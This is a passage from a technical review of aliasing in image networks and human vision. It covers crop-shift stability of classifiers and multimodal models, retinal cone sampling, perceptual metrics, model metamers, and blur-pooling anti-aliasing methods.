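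### Whether networks learn to filter before they downsample

A network could in principle avoid aliasing by learning its own low-pass filters, and training would favour such filters if aliasing did enough damage. Ribeiro and Schön checked whether the ResNet-34 whose spectra they examined, which has 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet, had learned them.

They sorted every frequency component that remained after subsampling into one of four groups: negligible, from the correct frequency only, from a single wrong frequency, or a mixture of several frequencies. If the network had learned to filter before subsampling, nearly all components would fall into the first two groups. About half did not, and most of those were mixtures, which are harder for later layers to undo than a single wrong frequency.

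The network had not learned to prevent aliasing, though it may have learned to reduce it. A component counted as aliased if even one wrong frequency exceeded the threshold, so a filter that reduced aliasing without eliminating it could leave the count unchanged.

Their ripple-pattern task, which involved telling apart 400 frequencies in noisy 32×32 images, suggests why training does little to make the network filter. ResNets that downsampled twice did better than fully connected networks that never downsampled. When the noise was stronger, adding channels improved accuracy, but adding layers did not help and sometimes reduced it. This fits their suggestion that later layers draw on overlapping information from many channels.

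But a network that can recover the information may still give different answers at different positions. Ribeiro and Schön did not shift the images, so their results do not show whether aliasing explains why answers change after a shift.

### Newer models under crop shifts

By the early 2020s, many researchers expected larger training sets to solve the problem. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested this on several newer models by shifting a 224×224 crop within photographs resized to 256×256. They chose 1,000 ImageNet images in which the object stays visible in every possible crop.

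They measured stability in two ways. Consistency is the probability that a randomly chosen shift leaves the output the same. The worst-case measure is the share of images whose output stays the same under every allowed shift. A one-pixel limit allows eight shifts (horizontal, vertical and diagonal).

They also applied each measure to both the predicted class and the model's internal representation, the list of numbers from which it computes the class. For each crop, they found which of 1,300 other images of the same class had the most similar representation, and checked whether a shift changed which image that was. People use these representations for many tasks besides classification, so a stable class label may not be enough.

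The table gives the percentage of cases that stayed the same under one-pixel crop shifts:

| Model | Class, random shift | Class, worst shift | Nearest neighbour, random shift | Nearest neighbour, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5 | 86.5 | 76.0 | 46.3 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 96.1 | 89.8 | 83.1 | 59.2 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 97.9 | 94.4 | 86.3 | 65.6 |
| OpenCLIP | 94.4 | 85.4 | 82.0 | 57.0 |
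| DINOv2 | 97.6 | 93.5 | 84.8 | 62.4 |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional design from 2022, and the small and large versions here were trained only on ImageNet. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion image-caption pairs, and DINOv2 on a large collection of unlabeled images.

The ResNet-50 changed its class after 5.5% of random shifts, close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss measured for crops with the PyTorch version. DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L changed theirs after 2.4% and 2.1%, so the best newer classifiers had cut the rate by more than half. Data alone does not explain the improvement. ConvNeXt-L was slightly more stable than DINOv2 on all four measures, and OpenCLIP was no more stable in its class than the ResNet-50. (The OpenCLIP class figures are not strictly comparable, because its accuracy was scored by comparing images with labelled neighbours instead of training a classifier on top.)

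The worst-case figures also show that the changes cluster on certain images, as expected from the typicality result. If each of the eight shifts independently had a 2.4% chance of changing the answer, about 82% of images would keep the same answer under all eight. For DINOv2, 93.5% did, and a minority of images were sensitive to several shifts.

For 37.6% of images, some one-pixel shift changed DINOv2's nearest neighbour. Keeping the same nearest neighbour is a much stricter test than keeping the same class. If two of the 1,300 candidates are almost equally similar to the query, a tiny change in the representation can swap their order. The percentage is therefore weak evidence of how far the representation moves.

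Larger shifts had a larger effect. The worst-case shift of up to nine pixels left DINOv2's predicted class unchanged for 84.2% of images and its nearest neighbour unchanged for 26.9%. Shifman and Weiss plotted DINOv2's probability for the correct class as the crop moved sideways and found that it rose and fell at regular intervals, which they attribute to the model's non-overlapping patches.

More recent tests of vision transformers give similar results, though for shifts of more than one pixel. Michaeli and Soudry applied random circular shifts to XCiT, a transformer that includes some convolutional layers. The smallest version gave the same answer after the shift for 83.7% of images, and a larger one for 91.4%. An attacker who could choose any whole-pixel shift of up to six pixels in each direction reduced the larger model's accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9%.

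They also found that the ranking of models depends on the kind of shift. A plain vision transformer lost more accuracy under crop shifts than XCiT and two other designs with a more convolution-like structure, but it did better than all three under shifts of a fraction of a pixel.

### Multimodal models

Given an image and a question, multimodal models answer in words. Most pass the image through a vision transformer and feed the resulting tokens to a language model. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) tested several of these multimodal models in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, using horizontal circular shifts of 4, 8, 12 and 16 pixels in each direction. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) applied the same eight shifts to newer open models and a different set of questions in *Same Answer, Different Representations*.

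| Model | Tested by | Shifts that changed the answer | Images with at least one change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 6% | 17% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Wani and colleagues | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Wani and colleagues | 9.7% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Wani and colleagues | 14.5% | 35.5% |

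These rates are not for one-pixel shifts, although Rosenfeld and colleagues show one example where a two-pixel shift changed Qwen2.5-VL's answer about whether a picture contained two butterflies. A circular shift of 16 pixels also moves a visible strip of the picture to the opposite side. Many models resize an image before processing it, so the size of a shift in the file can change before the image is divided into patches.

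On a broad set of questions, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 31% of the images with counting questions, compared with 14% for questions about the scene as a whole. The model's stability under visual changes in general correlated closely with its confidence (0.76).

Accuracy scores hide most of these changes. In one of Wani and colleagues' runs with Qwen3-VL-2B, 694 of about 28,000 shifted images turned a correct answer into a wrong one and 618 did the reverse, so the two nearly cancel out in the accuracy score.

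In the Gemma-3 family, the larger model was more accurate but less stable, whereas Gruver and colleagues found that larger image classifiers tend to be closer to equivariant. However, they measured how a vision network responds to very small movements, while Gemma-3's written answers also depend on its language model.

It is difficult to say how much of this instability comes from aliasing. Wani and colleagues also ran a smaller test that moved nothing in the picture. Blurring the images changed 8.0% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers and JPEG compression changed 7.4%, about as many as the shifts did in the main experiment. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, tested up to 15 slightly brighter or darker versions of each image. At least one version changed the answer for 9.6% of the images with GPT-5.5 and 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8. They did not test shifts,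 but their results show that 2026 models can change their answers for reasons unrelated to position. When a model has low confidence in an answer, almost any small alteration may change it.

### How much of the effect aliasing explains

For image classifiers, there is enough evidence to weigh aliasing against other possible causes, such as the new content that a crop shift brings in at the border. A diagonal shift of one pixel replaces 447 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224×224 crop, or 0.9%. New content cannot be the whole explanation, because Azulay and Weiss's black-background protocol adds none and still produced higher rates of changed answers than their crops. It should matter more for larger shifts, because a diagonal shift of nine pixels replaces 7.9% of the crop.

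Position encodings are another possible cause of shift sensitivity in vision transformers. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested this by shifting images circularly, moving DINOv2's features back into place and using them to label each region. The overlap with the correct regions fell from 0.762 to 0.760. A version of the model without position encodings scored 0.757 with and without the shift. The encodings therefore seem to have had little effect on this task, although the test did not measure how often a class label changes.

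Gruver and colleagues found indirect evidence of aliasing in ResNet-50. A given layer contributed almost the same share of the error whether the image was moved, rotated or rescaled. Convolution is designed to handle movement but not rotation, so they concluded that most of the error came from a cause common to all three transformations, which they identified as aliasing. This includes aliasing from activation functions as well as from subsampling.

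Shifman and Weiss also tested a version of ConvNeXt-T redesigned to prevent aliasing, which allows a rough estimate of how much aliasing contributes to these changes. Under random one-pixel crop shifts, the ordinary network changed its class 3.9% of the time and the alias-free one 0.95%. In the worst case, the rates were 10.2% and 2.7% for the class, and 40.8% and 10.2% for the nearest neighbour. The redesign removed about three quarters of the changes. With shifts of up to nine pixels, it removed only about half, which is consistent with new content at the border mattering more at that distance.

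These fractions probably overstate aliasing's effect, because the two networks differ in other ways. The alias-free one has different activation functions and was less accurate in this test (74.9% against 78.3%). It also handles image borders differently. An ordinary ConvNeXt pads its feature maps with zeros, which gives the network a fixed marker of the edge.

*Alias-Free Convnets* (2023), which introduced the redesigned network, includes a comparison that helps to separate the effects of padding and aliasing. Under crop shifts, the original ConvNeXt with zero padding was less robust than every other model tested, including a baseline version without zero padding. For shifts of up to ten pixels, the alias-free network's worst-case accuracy was at most 2.9 percentage points higher than that baseline's. Shifman and Weiss compared the alias-free network with the zero-padded one and found that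 its worst-case class stability was 12.5 points higher at nine pixels. Accuracy and stability are different measures, so the two gaps cannot be subtracted directly, but the difference in their size suggests that padding accounts for a substantial part of the improvement at larger shifts. Neither comparison shows how much padding contributes at one pixel.

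## What human vision does with fine detail, and how networks compare

Light-sensitive cells in the retina also sample images, recording brightness at separate points, so the sampling theorem applies to them as it does to a camera's pixels. Cones, the cells responsible for sharp daytime vision, are smallest in the fovea, the central area of the retina that people point at whatever they are looking at. The cross-sections in *The Photoreceptor Mosaic* show that cones elsewhere are larger and further apart.

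Unlike most networks, the eye blurs the image before sampling it. People still see aliasing under some conditions.

### Optical blur and cone spacing

Vision researchers measure spatial frequency in cycles per degree of visual angle. A thumb at arm's length covers about two degrees. Cones in the fovea form a roughly hexagonal pattern, like coins pushed together on a table. If the centres of neighbouring cones are s degrees apart, the rows of cones are (√3/2)s apart. The Nyquist limit is half the number of rows per degree, or 1/(√3s). *Aliasing in Human Foveal Vision* (Williams, 1985) used a spacing of 0.62 minutes of arc (sixtieths of a degree) and obtained a limit of 56 cycles per degree.

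The eye's optics stop passing detail at almost the same spatial frequency as the cones' Nyquist limit. Yellott (1982), in *Spectral analysis of spatial sampling by photoreceptors*, put both limits near 60 cycles per degree at the centre of the fovea. Blur increases gradually below the optical cutoff. According to Williams, only about a tenth of a pattern's contrast reaches the cones at 56 cycles per degree, even in the best conditions. Each cone also averages the light across its width, much as an average-pooling window does, but cones are too narrow for this to filter much. Yellott calculated that 90% of the contrast remains after this averaging at 60 cycles per degree and 70% at 120.

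The optics and cones match closely only at the centre of the fovea. Six degrees away, the cones are about 1/30 of a degree apart, which gives a Nyquist limit of 15 cycles per degree, while the optics still pass detail up to about 60. If the cones there formed a regular grid, stripes of 25 cycles per degree would look like stripes of 5. People do not normally see such false patterns, and Yellott proposed that the irregular arrangement of the cones prevents them.

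### What irregular spacing changes

Sampling an image multiplies it by an array of points. In the spectrum, this replaces each wave in the image with a copy of the array's spectrum, centred on that wave's frequency. The spectrum of a regular grid is a set of sharp peaks, so each wave produces a few sharp false waves, called aliases. The spectrum of an irregular array has a single sharp peak at zero, surrounded at some distance by a broad ring of noise. The true wave remains, but the energy that would have formed an alias spreads over many frequencies and directions.

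To test whether real cones are irregular enough for this, Yellott took a photograph of a patch of human fovea about a fifth of a degree wide and punched a pinhole in black paper for each cone. He laid the paper over printed stripes and measured the spectrum of the result with a laser. When he used a regular square grid with the same average spacing, stripes of 80 cycles per degree produced a strong false pattern at 27 cycles per degree. With the cone pattern, the same stripes produced noise with no peak at 27.

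The noise ring in the cone pattern's spectrum began at about 100 cycles per degree, so images with no detail above 50 or 60 would pick up almost no noise in the range people can see. Yellott concluded that disorder in the cone pattern prevents aliasing even in the fovea. A convolutional network samples on a regular grid, so it lacks this protection.

### Aliasing that people can see

Williams tested this in living eyes, using two laser beams that entered the pupil at separate points and interfered to form stripes directly on the retina. The contrast of these stripes depends very little on the eye's optics, and moving the two points further apart makes the stripes finer. Eleven observers, two of whom knew nothing about the purpose of the experiment, looked at stripes above 60 cycles per degree and drew or described what they saw.

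Up to about 45 cycles per degree, people saw ordinary stripes across the whole field. At about 60 they could no longer see the stripes, but most observers saw a ring of very fine wavy lines around the point they were looking at. The ring shrank as the frequency rose, and between 90 and 100 it closed into a patch that looked like a fingerprint or a zebra's coat. The patch disappeared abruptly between 150 and 160. Drawings made weeks apart showed the same pattern.

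If the cones cause this pattern, it should be coarsest when the stripes have the same spacing as the rows of cones, because a wave of one cycle per sample folds to a frequency of zero. Three observers adjusted the stripes until the false pattern was as coarse as possible, which gave stripe spacings of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.57 minutes of arc, close to the anatomical estimate of 0.54 for the rows of cones. A coarser array of cells later in the visual system would have produced larger values, so the cones are the likely source.

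This result contradicts Yellott's conclusion about the fovea. Observers could follow single curved stripes for more than half a degree, which is possible only if the cones are locally quite regular. Optical blur is therefore the fovea's main protection against aliasing. At 110 cycles per degree, the false pattern became visible when the laser stripes had a contrast of about 20%. The eye's optics pass less than a tenth of the contrast at that frequency, so no ordinary scene can make the false pattern visible.

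The irregular arrangement of cones may matter more outside the fovea. Some observers described a faint graininess there, which is how scattered aliases should look. However, *The Invisible Cone Mosaic* questions how much the disorder helps, because people are almost as sensitive to aliasing where the cones are disordered as where they are regular. It also notes that small focusing errors greatly reduce contrast at high frequencies, and that the periphery is probably less well focused than the fovea. Even with laser stripes, the most visible aliasing had only about five times the contrast needed to detect it.

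Aliasing in peripheral vision can be seen on an ordinary monitor, without a laser. In *Effect of window size on detection acuity and resolution acuity*, Anderson, Evans and Thibos (1996) viewed striped patches either straight ahead or 30 degrees to the side, with lenses to correct the focus for each direction. In one task they had to say which of two intervals contained stripes, and in the other whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. When the patches were straight ahead, they could name the direction of even the finest stripes they could detect. When the patches were to the side, they could detect stripes too fine for them to name the direction, and these looked like aliased patterns. The two limits were the same when the patch contained less than one full cycle.

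People can sometimes judge a pattern correctly despite aliasing. In *Cone spacing and the visual resolution limit*, Williams and Coletta (1987) found that observers sometimes saw laser stripes at the correct angle at spatial frequencies up to about 1.5 times the cones' nominal Nyquist limit. Identifying the stripes' direction takes much less information than reconstructing the whole image from the samples. Similarly, Ribeiro and Schön's network identified ripple patterns from heavily aliased feature maps.

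### Viewing distance

The fine patterns that matter for image classifiers are usually far coarser than the ones in these experiments. A 224-pixel image that is 10 cm wide and viewed from 57 cm spans 10 degrees, so it has 22.4 pixels per degree. The finest stripes it can contain alternate at every pixel and have a frequency of 11.2 cycles per degree. That is about a fifth of the Nyquist limit at the centre of the fovea. It is also below the limit of 15 cycles per degree for cones six degrees from the centre, and the edge of the image is only five degrees out when a person looks at its middle.

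Stripes of this width are also close to the width people see best. In Williams's experiment, contrast sensitivity peaked at about 10 cycles per degree. Contrast here is the difference between the lightest and darkest values divided by their sum, and sensitivity is one divided by the lowest contrast a person can detect. Williams gives 200 to 300 as typical peak values for laser stripes, so in good conditions people can detect contrasts of 0.3% to 0.5%.

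A faint fine pattern can still go unnoticed because its contrast is too low to see at that frequency. If stripes alternate between one step above and one step below a mid-grey of 128, their contrast in pixel values is 2/256, or 0.8%. A typical display roughly doubles this when converting pixel values to light. The eye's optics then remove some of the contrast, and in a photograph the surrounding detail masks the stripes, making them harder to see. This masking also affected the laser experiment, where the speckle of laser light lowered sensitivity well below the usual range. Sensitivity returned to normal when Williams replaced 90% of the laser light with ordinary light.

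The common adversarial limit of 8/255 allows much stronger patterns. Stripes that alternate between eight steps above and eight steps below mid-grey have a contrast of about 6% in pixel values. A person at this distance should see them easily on a plain grey background, but they may be hard to spot in grass or fur.

The answer changes with distance. For an image 10 cm wide:

| Viewing distance | Width of image | Frequency of the finest stripes |
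|---|---|---|
| 28 cm | 20 degrees | 5.6 cycles per degree |
| 57 cm | 10 degrees | 11.2 cycles per degree |
| 1.15 m | 5 degrees | 22.4 cycles per degree |
| 2.9 m | 2 degrees | 56 cycles per degree |
| 5.7 m | 1 degree | 112 cycles per degree |

From 2.9 metres, the finest stripes reach the cones' Nyquist limit, and the eye's optics remove most of their contrast. From 5.7 metres, nobody can see them at any contrast. Whether a change to an image is imperceptible therefore depends on the viewing distance and the display as well as on the image.

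The network receives the same 224 pixels in every case. Its first stride-2 layer has a Nyquist limit of 0.25 cycles per pixel, or 5.6 cycles per degree when the image spans 10 degrees. After a total stride of 32, the limit falls to 0.35 cycles per degree. Networks can therefore alias detail that a person at a desk sees as texture.

A one-pixel shift is also large enough for the eye to detect. When the image spans 10 degrees, one pixel covers 2.7 minutes of arc, or more than four foveal cones. If people ignore such a shift, the reason must be how the brain processes the image rather than how the cones sample it.

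### Human and network judgements of shifted images

Ghildyal and Liu (2022), in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*, measured how well people notice small shifts. They took a 256×256 crop from each of 50 photographs, took a second crop shifted by zero to nine pixels, and showed the two side by side. Thirty participants judged whether the crops were the same, giving 150 responses for each shift size.

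| Shift in pixels | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses of "same" | 93.3% | 80.7% | 56.0% | 34.7% | 26.7% | 10.0% |

Participants called the crops different in 19.3% of trials with a one-pixel shift, compared with 6.7% of trials with no shift. With a two-pixel shift, they noticed the difference almost half the time. They had been told there might be a shift, which probably made them more alert. In a pilot study without this hint, many people mistakenly thought they should compare the objects in the pictures. Noticing a shift is also quite different from labelling the picture differently because of it, as classifiers do on a few per cent of ordinary crops.

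The study mainly tested similarity metrics, which estimate how alike two images look to people. One widely used metric, LPIPS, passes both images through a classification network and adds up the differences between their feature maps. Ghildyal and Liu used a dataset in which people had judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original. They shifted both distorted images by one pixel, left the original in place, and counted how often a metric's ranking of the two reversed. They also showed viewers one example in which the shift reversed LPIPS's ranking, and no viewer's preference changed. They did not measure how often the shift would change people's preferences across the whole dataset.

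They then retrained LPIPS with blur pooling, Zhang's method of applying a small fixed blur just before subsampling. In three of the networks they tried, they changed only the pooling layers:

| Network inside LPIPS | Reversals, ordinary pooling | Reversals, blur pooling | Agreement with people, ordinary pooling | Agreement with people, blur pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 3.01% | 0.66% | 70.03 | 70.05 |
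| ResNet-18 | 2.67% | 0.82% | 69.86 | 69.95 |
| SqueezeNet | 7.41% | 2.03% | 69.61 | 69.24 |

Blur pooling removed between two thirds and four fifths of the reversals and barely changed how well the metric agreed with people about unshifted images.

The position of the blur made a large difference in AlexNet, the usual network for LPIPS, which begins with a convolution of stride 4. The ordinary version reversed its preference in 2.87% of cases. Splitting the stride between the convolution and a blurred subsampling step, along with wider padding, reduced this to 1.46%. When the convolution had a stride of 1, so that it discarded nothing before the blur, the rate fell to 0.66%. A learned blur that adapts to image content helped much less, with rates between 2.63% and 2.95%.

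Causes other than aliasing may also contribute to these improvements. Only one image in each pair moves, so even a perfectly shift-equivariant network would produce feature maps that no longer line up. Blurring makes neighbouring values more similar, so misaligned maps differ less, with or without aliasing. The simplest metric in the study, which compares pixels directly without subsampling, still reversed its preference in 3.59% of cases. Training can also help. PIM-1, a metric trained on neighbouring video frames, reversed its preference in 0.79% of cases. But the AlexNet results suggest that aliasing plays a part, since they improved when the network discarded fewer samples before the blur.

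Ghildyal and Liu also tested whether the metrics could predict which shifted pairs their participants would call the same. Anti-aliasing improved the predictions slightly. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the redesigned AlexNet version scored 0.771, compared with 0.740 for an ordinary version trained in the same way. With VGG, the score rose only from 0.769 to 0.775.

### Metamers of networks with less aliasing

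Researchers use shift tests to find changes that people ignore but that alter a network's output. Conversely, a network can give the same response to two images that look completely different to a person. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for such images. They started with random noise and adjusted its pixels step by step until it produced nearly the same activations as a photograph at a chosen stage of a network. Because every later stage depends only on the chosen one, the network also assigns the resulting image, called a model metamer, the same class as the photograph.

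People then saw each metamer for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories, such as dog or airplane. If a network discards only information that people also don't use to recognise objects, people should recognise its metamers. People recognised metamers from the early stages of standard networks, but their accuracy fell to near chance for those from the last stages, many of which looked like noise.

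Aliasing could contribute to this mismatch. A fine pattern and a coarse one can have identical samples after subsampling, so a metamer can contain the fine pattern where the photograph had the coarse one, and the two would look very different to a person. A low-pass filter before the subsampling prevents this substitution, so the metamer has to reproduce the photograph's coarse structure. The metamer may still contain high frequencies that the filter removes, but people can often recognise an object through fine noise. A real layer has many channels, which rule out some of these substitutions, so an experiment is needed to measure the size of the effect.

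Feather and colleagues compared a standard AlexNet with LowpassAlexNet, a version modified to reduce aliasing when it downsamples. People recognised metamers from the modified network's intermediate stages much more often than those from the standard network's, but there was little improvement at the final stages.

The comparison included a third network, VOneAlexNet, whose first layers imitate the primary visual cortex and receive added noise during training. It resisted adversarial perturbations about as well as LowpassAlexNet, and both did better than the standard AlexNet. But people found LowpassAlexNet's metamers substantially easier to recognise than VOneAlexNet's. Greater adversarial robustness alone therefore cannot explain the improvement, and reduced aliasing is a more likely cause.

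LowpassAlexNet's metamers may also have been easier to recognise just because they looked smoother. Feather and colleagues tested smoothness separately by generating metamers from a standard AlexNet with a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels. The penalty made the metamers easier to recognise, but they were still harder to recognise than metamers from an adversarially trained network, and much harder than photographs. The smoothed metamers were not compared with LowpassAlexNet's, so smoothness may explain some of LowpassAlexNet's gain.

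LowpassAlexNet's intermediate metamers were also easier for other networks to recognise. This suggests that the standard AlexNet is insensitive to some differences that both people and other networks detect, and that reducing aliasing removes some of these peculiarities. The test measures recognition, not how the eye's photoreceptor mosaic samples an image, but Feather and colleagues consider the result consistent with the idea that biological vision avoids aliasing.

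An earlier paper, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems* (2019), found the same pattern in networks that recognise speech. Reducing the aliasing from pooling made the networks' metamers easier for people to recognise, except those from the deepest layers. In both vision and hearing, aliasing seems to cause part of the mismatch with human perception in a network's middle layers, while something else causes the mismatch in the last layers. Feather and colleagues found equally unrecognisable late-stage metamers in networks trained without labels, so training on labelled categories does not explain the mismatch in the last layers.

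## Blurring before subsampling

In 2019 Zhang pointed out that a network can combine max pooling with blurring by taking the maximum at every position, blurring the result, and then subsampling. Network designers had previously treated max pooling and average pooling, which blurs, as alternatives.

### Zhang's construction

The same change works for every common downsampling layer. In the formulas below, the operations run from right to left, k is the width of the window or kernel, s is the stride and m is the width of the blur.

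| Layer | Usual form | With blur pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | Subsample(s) ∘ Max(k) | Subsample(s) ∘ Blur(m) ∘ Max(k) |
| Strided convolution | ReLU ∘ Conv(k, stride s) | Subsample(s) ∘ Blur(m) ∘ ReLU ∘ Conv(k, stride 1) |
| Average pooling | Subsample(s) ∘ Average(k) | Subsample(s) ∘ Blur(m) |

The blur acts on each feature map separately and has no learned weights. Software combines the blur with the subsampling and computes it only at the positions that will be kept.

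Zhang's three main kernels are [1, 1], [1, 2, 1] and [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], each divided by its sum. For an image, the kernel is multiplied by itself to make a square grid, so [1, 2, 1] becomes a 3×3 grid with 4 in the centre, 2 at the sides and 1 in the corners, all divided by 16. The kernel [1, 1] is the box filter of average pooling, with response cos(πf). Convolving it with itself gives [1, 2, 1], and convolving that with itself gives [1, 4, 6, 4, 1], so their responses are cos²(πf) and cos⁴(πf). Zhang also tried a seven-wide kernel, [1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1], on CIFAR-10. The table shows how much of a wave's amplitude survives each blur:

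| Kernel | 0.1 cycles per pixel | 0.2 | 0.25 (new Nyquist limit) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1] | 95% | 81% | 71% | 31% | 0% |
| [1, 2, 1] | 90% | 65% | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| [1, 4, 6, 4, 1] | 82% | 43% | 25% | 1% | 0% |
| [1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6, 1] | 74% | 28% | 13% | 0.1% | 0% |

Wider kernels suppress aliases better but also weaken detail that the coarse grid could have carried correctly.

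In the max-pooling example, the dense row was [0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1], and subsampling kept either [0, 1, 0, 1] or [1, 1, 1, 1], depending on the shift. Blurring the dense row with [1, 2, 1] turns it into [.5, .75, 1, .75, .5, .75, 1, .75]. The two possible outputs become [.5, 1, .5, 1] and [.75, .75, .75, .75], which are closer but not equal. They have the same mean because the blur removes the wave of 0.5 cycles per pixel. They still differ because the wave of 0.25 cycles per pixel, which is at the new Nyquist limit, keeps half its strength. The five-wide kernel leaves a quarter of that wave's original strength, and the first output becomes [.625, .875, .625, .875].

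The blur has to come after the maximum because taking the maximum creates new high frequencies. If the [1, 2, 1] blur is applied before the maximum, the original row [0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1] gives [.25, .75, .25, .75] and the row shifted by one pixel gives [.75, .75, .75, .75], so their means differ again. Zhang tried this order in a VGG trained on CIFAR-10. With the seven-wide kernel, accuracy was 92.6%, compared with 93.2% when the blur came after the maximum, and consistency was 98.6%, compared with 98.8%. Blurring first was still more consistent than not blurring, since removing fine detail before the maximum leaves less of it afterwards.

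Letting the network learn the blur did not help either. Zhang started from the fixed three-wide and five-wide kernels and let training adjust them, requiring only that they stay symmetrical. Accuracy did not drop, but consistency fell from 98.0% to 97.5% with the three-wide kernel and from 98.4% to 97.3% with the five-wide one. The training loss does not directly reward smooth filters.

### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

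Blur pooling had its largest effect on CIFAR-10 networks trained without shifted images. A VGG with ordinary max pooling gave two circularly shifted versions of an image the same label 88.1% of the time, and the seven-wide blur raised this to 98.1%. The blur also raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.0% on randomly shifted test images and from 91.6% to 93.0% on unshifted ones.

Training on shifted copies made the ordinary VGG much more consistent, at 96.6%, and adding the seven-wide blur raised this to 98.8%. In this case the blur lowered accuracy on shifted images from 93.8% to 93.2%. Zhang also tested the networks against an adversary who could choose the worst circular shift for each image. The VGG with the seven-wide blur, trained without shifted images, did better than the ordinary VGG trained with them.

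On ImageNet the gains were smaller. These are the results for the five-wide kernel:

| Network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, blur pooling | Consistency, ordinary | Consistency, blur pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.6% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 72.3% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 71.4% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 75.0% | 88.8% | 90.4% |
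| MobileNet-v2 | 71.9% | 72.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

The three blur kernels raised ResNet-50's consistency by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points and its accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9. Doubling the number of layers instead (ResNet-101) raised consistency by 0.6 points and accuracy by 1.2. But the five-wide blur reduced the share of shifted pairs that received different labels by only about a fifth, from 10.8% to 8.7%. In the CIFAR-10 VGG trained without shifted images, the widest blur reduced that share by more than four fifths.

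The gap may be partly because Zhang did not add blurring to every strided layer in the ImageNet networks. The first strided convolution in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet-v2 kept its ordinary stride, because running it at stride 1 on the full-size image would have taken too much computation. In AlexNet, whose first convolution has a stride of 4, Zhang applied blurring to only part of the downsampling. These layers process the image at its highest resolution, and Ghildyal and Liu's later results with AlexNet suggest that applying blurring to all of their downsampling makes a large difference.

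Zhang also tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, which contains test photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, such as noise, blur, fog and compression. The five-wide blur kernel reduced the mean error rate from 60.6% to 58.1%. The improvement was larger for fine-grained damage. Error fell from 55.2% to 50.8% on pixelated images and from 68.7% to 64.3% on images with Gaussian noise. It barely changed on images with motion blur or elastic distortion. A related test, ImageNet-P, uses short clips in which a picture changes slightly from frame to frame. ResNet-50's prediction changed between consecutive frames 7.9% of the time without the blur and 6.9% with it. For clips in which the picture only moved, the rate fell from 4.9% to 3.8%.

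### Where to put the filters

Zhang put a blur at almost every downsampling layer, including layers whose kernels were wide enough to learn one. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued for fewer blurs, on the grounds that a layer needs a fixed one only if nothing between the last source of high frequencies and the subsampling step can learn to filter. The clearest case is the strided skip connection, whose 1×1 kernel is too small to learn a blur. Adding one there gave the largest single gain in their ResNet-50 experiments.

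Vasconcelos and colleagues also blurred and subsampled the convolution's output before applying the ReLU, whereas Zhang applied the ReLU first, then blurred and subsampled. They reasoned that high frequencies from an activation function do no harm until the next subsampling step, and that the layers in between may be able to use them.

Three-wide filters at all strided layers except the first convolution raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.49% to 77.47%. Filtering everywhere lowered accuracy, to 61.52% in the worst arrangement, which had seven-wide blurs before and after every convolution. EfficientNet-B0, which has no strided skip connections, gained less than ResNet-50, rising from 76.40% to 76.65%.

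In a direct comparison on ImageNet, Zhang's version of ResNet-50 scored 77.2% and theirs 77.5%, against 76.7% for the unmodified network. The gap between the two modified networks was wider on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the same classes. Their network scored 25.2%, Zhang's 24.1% and the unmodified one 24.4%.

Most of their apparent 6.7-point improvement over the published ResNet-50 on corrupted images may come from differences in training rather than from the filters. On ImageNet-C, with errors measured relative to AlexNet's, the published network scored 76.7, Zhang's version 73.4 and theirs 70.0, where lower is better. But an unmodified ResNet-50 trained with their own code for twice as many epochs scored 71.2.

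### Filters that adapt to content or depth

A fixed kernel applies the same blur everywhere in a feature map. In *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets* (2020), Zou, Xiao and colleagues gave the example of a picture with sharp-edged objects in front of a noisy background. A blur strong enough to keep the noise from aliasing also smears the edges. To avoid this, their layer predicts a separate set of blur weights at each position for each of eight groups of channels.

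| ResNet-101 on ImageNet | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | 77.7% | 90.6% |
| Fixed blur, 3×3 | 78.4% | 91.6% |
| Adaptive blur, 3×3 | 79.0% | 91.8% |
| Fixed blur, 5×5 | 77.7% | 91.8% |
| Adaptive blur, 5×5 | 78.6% | 92.2% |

Adapting the blur helped accuracy more than consistency. The wider fixed blur lost all the accuracy the narrower one had gained, while the adaptive version kept most of it, which fits the idea that a uniform blur destroys useful edges. The method also helped in tasks that require outlining objects. On the COCO dataset, the average precision of the outlines rose from 36.1 without a blur to 36.8 with a fixed one and 37.2 with an adaptive one.

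Vasconcelos and colleagues objected that the adaptive layer adds trainable and nonlinear parts, so some of its advantage may come from the network's extra capacity. In Ghildyal and Liu's tests of similarity metrics, a blur that adapted to content was much less effective than a fixed one against one-pixel shifts.

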